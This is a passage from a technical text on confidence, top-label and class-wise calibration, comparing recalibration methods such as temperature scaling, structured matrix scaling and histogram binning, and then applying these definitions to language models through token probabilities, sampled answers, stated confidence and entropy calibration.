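After temperature scaling, Kull and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network passed the test for confidence calibration but failed the one for class-wise calibration. The table shows how the choice of recalibration method affects both kinds of calibration, using binned errors and p-values from the pseudo-label tests. The class-wise errors are averages over the ten classes, calculated from the sums in the paper's supplement.

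| Recalibration | Confidence ECE | p-value | Class-wise ECE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0451 | below 0.001 | 0.0095 | below 0.0001 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0078 | 0.017 | 0.0048 | below 0.0001 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0077 | 0.005 | 0.0032 | 0.0006 |
| Dirichlet, simple penalty | 0.0052 | 0.281 | 0.0032 | 0.0096 |
| Dirichlet, ODIR | 0.0084 | 0.005 | 0.0029 | 0.0158 |
| Matrix scaling, ODIR | 0.0073 | 0.076 | 0.0029 | 0.0249 |

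At the 1% level, temperature scaling passes only the confidence test, and Dirichlet calibration with ODIR passes only the class-wise test. Of the methods in the table, only matrix scaling with ODIR passes both. These results depend on the level, since no method passes the class-wise test at 5%. The difference between 0.0096 and 0.0158 is far too small to prefer one Dirichlet penalty over the other, but temperature scaling fails the class-wise test much more clearly.

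Kull and colleagues contradict themselves about the temperature-scaled network's probabilities for class 2. The earlier discussion of reliability diagrams described them as too low, but the group's conference slides show that the probabilities were too high. Of the images to which the network gave a 90% probability of class 2, only 76% belonged to it. After Dirichlet calibration, the share was 90%. The published version of their paper gives the binned error for class 2 alone as 0.0098 after temperature scaling and 0.0033 after Dirichlet calibration. The temperature-scaled probabilities for class 4 were too low.

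Recalibration methods with more parameters do not always work better. On six CIFAR-100 networks, the class-wise test rejected calibration at the 1% level for every method, except for temperature scaling on one network. Temperature scaling has only one parameter.

### Structured matrix scaling

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, argue that temperature scaling is too simple even for textbook problems. If each class's features are normally distributed and the classifier is a softmax regression, the correct recalibration contains squares and products of the logits. If all the classes also have the same covariance matrix, these terms vanish and matrix scaling is exactly right. The full quadratic version would need about $K^3$ parameters, so Berta et al. use matrix scaling instead and look for a better way to regularize it.

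Their method first applies temperature scaling, so that the same penalties suit classifiers with high or low confidence. It then fits a matrix with $1 + v_k$ on the diagonal and $M_{ij}$ elsewhere, plus a shift $b_k$ for each class. Separate penalties on $v$, $M$ and $b$ grow with the number of parameters in each group and shrink as the number of recalibration cases rises. The result therefore stays close to temperature scaling when there are few cases and can use the whole matrix when there are many. A simpler version, structured vector scaling, leaves out $M$.

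Berta and colleagues compared the methods on 65 tabular data sets with seven kinds of model and three splits of each data set, for a total of 1,365 experiments. The table shows the average change in loss on test data, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
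| Structured vector scaling | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

Matrix scaling without a penalty worsens results overall. It fails badly on CIFAR-100 networks, where it raises the log-loss by between 8 and 38. With the structured penalties, the extra parameters improve the average result.

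The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dirichlet calibration, because Berta and colleagues fixed its penalty at a default value to save time. With that setting, it raised the log-loss of all five CIFAR-100 networks they tested. Kull and colleagues had tuned their penalties for each of the same five networks and got much better results. Across the two papers, the average reduction in log-loss was 0.636 for tuned matrix scaling with ODIR, 0.631 for structured matrix scaling and 0.593 for temperature scaling. The main advantage of structured matrix scaling on these networks is therefore convenience, since with default settings it does about as well as the tuned method. On the tabular data, it also ran roughly 70 times faster than Dirichlet calibration.

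### A two-class problem for each claim

All of these methods adjust the whole vector, whichever definition of calibration is chosen. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* instead bases the method on the definition. Confidence, top-label and class-wise calibration each consist of statements about a single probability and a yes-or-no outcome, so Gupta and Ramdas turn each definition into one or more two-class problems and apply an ordinary two-class method, such as Platt scaling or histogram binning, to each problem.

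| Definition | Problems | Cases in each | Score to correct | Label is 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | All | Confidence | the predicted class is right |
| Top-label | $K$, one per predicted class $l$ | Those predicted to be $l$ | Confidence | the case belongs to $l$ |
| Class-wise | $K$, one per class $l$ | All | Probability of $l$ | the case belongs to $l$ |

Suppose a recalibration case has the predicted vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and belongs to class 2. For confidence calibration, it contributes a score of 0.6 with label 0. For top-label calibration, it contributes the same pair, but only to the problem for class 1. For class-wise calibration, it contributes to all three problems, with 0.6 and label 0 for class 1, 0.3 and label 1 for class 2, and 0.1 and label 0 for class 3.

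For a new case, the confidence version applies its single correction to the classifier's confidence, while the top-label version applies the correction for the predicted class. Both keep the original predicted class, so the accuracy cannot change. The class-wise version corrects each of the $K$ probabilities separately and does not rescale the results to sum to 1.

#### Dividing by the total

Most earlier work on two-class methods also divided the class-wise version's corrected probabilities by their total. This undoes part of the correction, as it does for the earlier patients whose separately calibrated probabilities were (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), with true frequencies of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

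| Separately calibrated | Divided by the total | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.556, 0.333, 0.111) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.455, 0.182, 0.364) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |

The division leaves no class calibrated on its own, although all of them were before, and raises the average class-wise error from 0 to 0.033. The whole-vector L1 error barely changes, falling from 0.100 to 0.099, so the division mostly spreads the error in the bronchitis probability over all three diseases.

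*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* reports the same effect on real networks. Gupta and Ramdas recalibrated with 5,000 images and tested on 10,000, using 15 bins. These are the results for their ResNet-50.

| Recalibration | Class-wise, CIFAR-10 | Class-wise, CIFAR-100 | Top-label, CIFAR-10 | Top-label, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0046 | 0.0022 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
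| Temperature scaling | 0.0042 | 0.0020 | 0.022 | 0.114 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0035 | 0.0020 | 0.020 | 0.113 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.0035 | 0.0066 | 0.019 | 0.322 |
| Binning by class, divided by the total | 0.0050 | 0.0023 | 0.018 | 0.081 |
| Binning by class, not divided | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | – | – |
| Binning by predicted class | – | – | 0.020 | 0.143 |

Binning without the division has the lowest class-wise error of any method in the table, but with the division its error is slightly higher than with no recalibration. Omitting the division lowered the class-wise error on all eight networks in the study. Binning had a poor reputation in multiclass problems, and Gupta and Ramdas attribute much of it to the division.

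#### When matching the definition costs too much data

Binning by predicted class raised the top-label error on CIFAR-100 to 0.143, whereas temperature scaling lowered it slightly, to 0.114. With 15 bins for each predicted class, each corrected confidence is the accuracy on about three calibration images. The test set has only about seven images per bin, which adds more noise. Sampling error in the two sets could alone produce a measured error of about 0.14.

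Class-wise binning followed by division had the lowest top-label error, 0.081, although it is not designed for top-label calibration. This is probably because it uses all 5,000 images for every class. A method designed for the chosen definition is therefore the better choice only if each of its two-class problems has enough data.

Binning by predicted class works better with ten classes. On CIFAR-10, it was about as good as the other methods on average, and it reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, for any predicted class and confidence level, from 0.315 for the original ResNet-50 to 0.107. Temperature scaling left that gap at 0.305.

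For unbalanced data, Gupta and Ramdas recommend fixing the number of cases per bin and letting the number of bins vary. In their forest data, the classifier predicted the rarest type for only 183 recalibration cases. With 100 cases per bin, that type got a single bin, and its error after recalibration was similar to the most common type's. With 50 bins for every type, the errors for the rare types were higher.

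### Repairs with a guarantee

A fitted curve can leave errors that nobody can measure reliably, because its outputs vary continuously. Histogram binning avoids this. It sorts the recalibration cases by score, divides them into bins, and replaces every score in a bin with the share of the bin's cases that have label 1. If each bin has at least $k$ cases, Gupta and Ramdas prove that the expected error satisfies

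$$E[\mathrm{ECE}] \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2k}},$$

apart from a tie-breaking term that can be as small as one likes. The expectation averages over random draws of the recalibration data. The bound is 0.10 for 50 cases per bin, 0.05 for 200 and 0.01 for 5,000. Its form is easy to understand, since the share of 1s among $k$ independent labels has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, and the bound is $\sqrt{2}$ times that.

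The bound holds for top-label error if the method bins by predicted class, and for class-wise error if it bins each class separately without dividing the scores by their total. Gupta and Ramdas do not know how to prove it for the divided version. The bound requires that the recalibration cases and future cases be drawn independently from the same population and, for top-label calibration, that the classifier predict every class for at least $k$ recalibration cases. It makes no other assumption about the classifier or about how the true frequency varies with the score, and no scaling method can offer a guarantee that general.

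The average can still hide a bad bin. A stricter result for top-label calibration covers every predicted class and confidence at once. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, no gap exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/(k\alpha))}{2(k-1)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recalibration cases. For 5,000 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 0.28 with 50 cases per bin and 0.07 with 500. Larger bins give a tighter bound but a coarser forecast. A single bin for all the cases would have the tightest bound and output one constant.

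#### Scaling-binning

Kumar and colleagues wanted a method that also has a limited set of outputs but needs less data. Their scaling-binning calibrator divides the recalibration cases into three parts.

1. On the first part, fit a smooth curve to the scores, as in Platt scaling.
2. On the second part, choose bins that contain equal numbers of the curve's values.
3. On the third part, calculate the average of the curve's values in each bin, and output that average for every future case in the bin.

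Scaling-binning differs from histogram binning in the last step, where it averages the curve's values in each bin instead of the labels. Labels are all 0 or 1, but the curve's values within a bin are close together, so their average is much less noisy. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with $B$ bins, histogram binning needs on the order of $B/\varepsilon^2$ cases, while scaling-binning needs about $1/\varepsilon^2 + B$. With 100 bins and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, histogram binning needs 250,000 cases and scaling-binning needs 2,600, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

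The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. With enough cases, and with high probability, the result satisfies

$$(\text{calibration error})^2 \le 2 \times (\text{error of the best curve in the family})^2 + \varepsilon^2.$$

If the best available S-shaped curve has an error of 0.05, the bound cannot fall below about 0.07, however much data there is. The proof also assumes that the family has a fixed number of parameters, that its curves are smooth and never give two scores the same output, and that the fit converges to the best curve. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't show how many cases a particular problem needs. However, because the outputs take only $B$ values, the debiased estimator can measure the remaining error on new data.

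On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated each class with 1,000 images and 100 bins, and scaling-binning had a 35% lower class-wise error than histogram binning. On ImageNet, also with 100 bins, its confidence error was one-fifth that of histogram binning. These settings are hard for histogram binning, which had only ten CIFAR-10 images per bin. The gap between the methods was smaller with fewer bins.

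### The CalArena benchmark

Papers that propose a recalibration method usually compare it with a few others on a few networks, and their conclusions often conflict. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tests dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of a data set and a trained model, covering both tabular and image data.

The methods are ranked by how much they lower the Brier score. Recalibration can only relabel or merge the groups of cases that share a prediction, so it cannot reduce the refinement loss. Any improvement in the Brier score must therefore come from better calibration, and merging too many cases worsens the score by increasing the refinement loss. Each method's win rate is the share of the other methods it beats, averaged over the experiments.

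Structured matrix scaling had the best overall win rate for problems with more than two classes. On image networks, it won nearly 95% of its comparisons, while the classifier without recalibration won fewer than 20%. On older kinds of tabular model, the figures were close to 70% and below 50%. On newer tabular models, it was level with vector scaling and with a method that fits a smooth spline to each class separately, then rescales the results to sum to one. The spline method tended to beat it on older tabular models when there were only three classes, but fell behind when data sets with more classes were included.

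The same four researchers developed structured matrix scaling and built the benchmark. They have published the predictions and code, but independent tests would still be useful. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of a win. In the earlier tabular experiments, which used much of the same data, structured matrix scaling lowered the Brier score by an average of only 0.0046.

Berta and colleagues found that binning methods ranked well by 15-bin confidence ECE but badly by the Brier score. On the older tabular models with more than two classes, binning was worse than no recalibration. Binning merges cases that the original classifier scored differently, and ECE does not measure the loss of that distinction.

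This ranking suits someone who wants good probability vectors for general use. The Brier score rewards whole-vector calibration, and Berta and colleagues warn that the order could change for weaker definitions. The score also does not reflect whether a method has a provable bound. A hospital that has to document the accuracy of one predicted diagnosis could reasonably accept a slightly worse Brier score to get such a bound, if it has a few hundred recalibration cases with that prediction.

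## Applying the definitions to language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so it is a classifier with a very large $K$, usually in the tens of thousands. Users usually care whether the answer is right rather than which token comes next, and the model doesn't directly output a probability that the answer is right. A calibration claim about a language model must therefore first specify the classes.

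### Tokens, letters and meanings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.30, "It's Paris" with 0.30, "Rome" with 0.32 and "It's Rome" with 0.08. If each word is one token, the model gives three different probability vectors, depending on whether the classes are full responses, first tokens or the cities named.

| Classes | Probabilities | Predicted class | Confidence |
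|---|---|---|---|
| First token | "Paris" 0.30, "It's" 0.38, "Rome" 0.32 | "It's" | 0.38 |
| Exact text of the answer | 0.30, 0.30, 0.32, 0.08 | "Rome" | 0.32 |
| Meaning of the answer | Paris 0.60, Rome 0.40 | Paris | 0.60 |

When the classes are exact texts, "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of a single answer, so "Rome" has the highest probability. Only the confidence in the last row refers to getting the capital right.

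Calibration over tokens does not guarantee calibration over meanings. Suppose a model correctly gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each as the first token, and then gives C a probability of 0.8 and D 0.2 as the second token, whether the first was A or B. If C follows A 90% of the time and B 70% of the time, C is the second token 80% of the time overall, so the token predictions have whole-vector calibration. But if AC and BD mean the same thing, the model gives that meaning a probability of $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$, while its true frequency is $0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60$.

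Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because one letter is the whole answer. Dividing the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D by their total gives a distribution over the four options. However, "B" stands for something different in every question, so a class-wise check of "B" mostly shows whether the model favours that position in the list.

### B-calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make the choice of classes explicit. A function $B$ takes a question $x$ and an answer text $z$ and returns one of $K$ classes. If $p(z \mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing $z$, the probability of class $k$ is

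$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Let $Y$ now be the text of the correct answer, $h$ the largest entry of $\pi_X$ and $c$ its class. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if

$$P(B(X,Y)=c \mid h) = h,$$

and it has the whole-vector version, B-calibration, if

$$P(B(X,Y)=k \mid \pi_X) = \pi_X(k) \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

These are the earlier definitions applied to $\pi_X$. They describe calibration over meanings if $B$ returns the meaning of an answer, but $B$ could also return a letter or the exact text.

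Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning, for most tasks with the help of another language model. They use the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. On average, this share slightly overstates the true probability of the most likely meaning. For example, if two meanings each have a true probability of 0.5, the larger group in 50 samples has an average share of about 0.56.

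### Why training on tokens might calibrate meanings

Developers first train a language model to minimise log-loss on the next token of existing text, and the result is called a base model. Adding up these losses over an answer gives the log-loss of the whole answer. Now suppose the model has confidence $h$ on some group of questions but accuracy $a$. One could multiply the probability of every text in the top class by $e^\tau$ and rescale so that the total is 1. This changes the average log-loss by

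$$\ln(1-h+he^\tau) - a\tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope is $h - a$, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so some adjustment lowers the loss unless $h = a$. With $h = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the best adjustment lowers it by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with $\tau$ depending only on the confidence, lowers its log-loss.

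The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that training has already made any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Whether this one is easy depends on how early the model can estimate the probabilities of its own possible answers, because it has to adjust tokens and not whole texts. The adjustment multiplies each candidate token's probability by

$$1 + (e^\tau - 1)\,g,$$

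up to rescaling, where $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if that token comes next. In the Paris example, $g$ is 1 for "Paris", 0 for "Rome" and $0.30/0.38 \approx 0.79$ for "It's". To lower the probability of Paris from 0.60 to 0.50, the first-token probabilities have to change from (0.30, 0.38, 0.32) to (0.25, 0.35, 0.40). A model can learn this only if it can work out $g$ before it has written anything.

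This reasoning does not extend to whole-vector calibration, where the adjustments would depend on the entire vector $\pi_x$. Nakkiran and colleagues consider that family of adjustments too large for a model to learn from its training data.

### Where calibration over meanings holds and fails

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on a different objective, such as reinforcement learning from human ratings. Nor does it give a reason to expect calibration when a model reasons at length before answering, because the model often can't predict at the start which answer it will reach.

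Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The models answered in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after written reasoning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. On the harder mathematics set, the Qwen3 base model with 14 billion parameters had smooth calibration errors of 0.024 and 0.030 in the two styles without reasoning.

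Many models with further training were overconfident. The post-trained version of the same Qwen3 model had a calibration error of 0.95 in one style. For an error that large, the model must be nearly certain of its answers and right at most about 5% of the time, so the error may partly come from answers in a format that the grading could not parse. A comparison of three related Mistral models is better evidence. Further training on example answers, still with log-loss, left calibration fairly good, while training on preferences between answers made it much worse.

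Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on mathematics. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, even though many of the 50 often differed from it.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism by training a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. As expected, models whose answers were hard to predict were also poorly calibrated. But the test covered only five Qwen models in three answer styles, and most of the poorly calibrated cases involved written reasoning, which could affect calibration for other reasons.

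Post-training doesn't always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that five became less calibrated and three became better calibrated. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066. These figures use an approximate confidence measure for free text, so they are not directly comparable with the sampled frequencies.

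### Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated confidence

Token probabilities are the signal that takes the least computation, and they suit single-letter answers. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, which tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. A common remedy is to take the $T$-th root of the product for an answer of $T$ tokens, but the results are no longer probabilities. In the Paris example they are 0.30, 0.55, 0.32 and 0.28, which add up to 1.45.

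Another problem is that once a model's reasoning has stated that the answer must be C, the token probability of C is close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in three models and found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. This problem affected the comparison, so it is not a fair test of token probabilities.

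One can use an answer's frequency across repeated runs as the model's confidence in it if the answers can be grouped by meaning. This method takes many runs per question, and it measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in all 50 runs gets a confidence of 1.

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It is the only one of these signals an ordinary user sees. In the main study by Michael and colleagues, 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. That gap depends on the mix of questions, since the models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

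One test of language models uses questions whose true probabilities are known from official life tables. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within a given number of years of the actual age.

| Guess has to be within | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

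Stated confidence changed too little with difficulty. Models built for long reasoning had an average ECE of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for the other models. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Small models can be far worse calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

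Studies disagree about which signal is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours stated confidence over sampled probabilities, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement among samples over stated confidence. The paper also shows that the ranking can change with the measurement method even when the answers stay the same.

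The names of the signals can also be misleading. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" for the probabilities of the digits in the model's stated confidence, not the probabilities of its answer. It uses "self-consistency" for the average stated confidence among the samples that agree on the most common answer. If three of four samples agree and state confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, this average is 0.80, whereas the sampled frequency is 0.75. Training the model to state better confidences lowered the ECE of this average from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones, but these results do not measure the calibration of sampled frequencies.

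### What confidence scores leave out

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families and found no calibration results. They want every benchmark to include a calibration score, and note that the standard scores need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. Reporting these scores would be a clear improvement, but those two inputs can only test confidence calibration.

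Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option in their multiple-choice questions, but their calibration scores use only the highest probability, so they miss errors in the others. Class-wise and top-label checks are rarely practical for open questions, because each distinct answer is a class and an answer such as "Paris" seldom comes up twice. One can still use each answer's share of the samples to check calibration at each rank, from the most frequent answer down.

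The same gap exists for tokens. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured the next-token confidence of 23 Pythia and Qwen base models and found ECEs of only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. They also fitted a correction that changes the top token's probability from $p$ to $g(p)$ and multiplies all the others by

$$\frac{1-g(p)}{1-p}.$$

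If the correction lowers the top entry of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to 0.4, the vector becomes (0.4, 0.36, 0.24), and the second token is still 1.5 times as likely as the third. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the method cannot detect errors in the ratios between the entries below the top one. For example, if the true frequencies were (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the method would leave the original vector unchanged because its top entry is already correct.

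They therefore also tried correcting the full distribution, using methods that included vector scaling, which adjusts each token separately. The table shows the reduction in log-loss on new text, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Model | Top-token correction | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 9.7 billion parameters | −0.019 | 0.864 |
| DataDecide (C4), 1.3 billion | 0.051 | 1.182 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.007 | 0.124 |

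For the Delphi model, the top-token correction slightly increased the loss, while vector scaling produced a real improvement. Vector scaling was fitted on more text, but that probably does not explain the difference, because temperature scaling gained almost nothing from the same extra text. All the improvements are small, less than 0.34% of the original log-loss for each of the 45 models tested. Like V-ECE estimates, these improvements are only lower bounds on the calibration error.

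### Entropy calibration

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a property of the full distribution over whole texts. Let $p_X(z)$ be the probability that the model continues a prompt $X$ with the text $z$, and let $Y$ be a continuation by a human. The model is entropy-calibrated if

$$E\Bigl[-\sum_z p_X(z)\ln p_X(z)\Bigr] = E\bigl[-\ln p_X(Y)\bigr].$$

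The left-hand side is the entropy of the model's own writing, which measures how unpredictable that writing is. The right-hand side is the model's log-loss on human writing. If the entropy is too high, the text tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the text becomes repetitive.

The difference between the two sides of the entropy calibration equation is a weighted calibration error with a single test function, $w_z = -\ln p_X(z)$, where each complete text is a class. Whole-vector calibration over texts therefore implies entropy calibration, but the converse is false. If a model gives three texts probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the two sides are equal because the errors fall on texts with the same predicted probability and cancel. The advantage of entropy calibration is that one can estimate both sides from samples, even though the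 number of possible texts is enormous.

Cao and colleagues tested base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming problems, with up to 1,024 tokens per text. The log-loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as a text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. This rise is compatible with well-calibrated next-token predictions on human text, because a model generating text has to continue from the slightly unusual tokens it has already produced, and the errors build up.

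Increasing model size reduces calibration error only slightly on ordinary text. The error falls roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for the articles and stories and −0.3 for code, so a model 100 times larger would have an error about 20% lower on ordinary text and 75% lower on code. The newer model families do better on ordinary text, with an exponent of about −0.13, which means an error about 45% lower for the same increase in size. Cao and colleagues suggest that models start to make mistakes after producing something rare, and ordinary text has a longer tail of rare words than code. Their simple model of this process predicts exponents close to the measured ones, but three data sets are too few to establish the explanation.

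Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy but raises the log-loss on human text, so the model covers less of what people write. Instruction tuning has the same effect, and it leaves the largest models with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that, given accurate predictions of how much entropy would follow each candidate token, one could adjust the token probabilities to achieve entropy calibration without increasing the log-loss. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token at every position.
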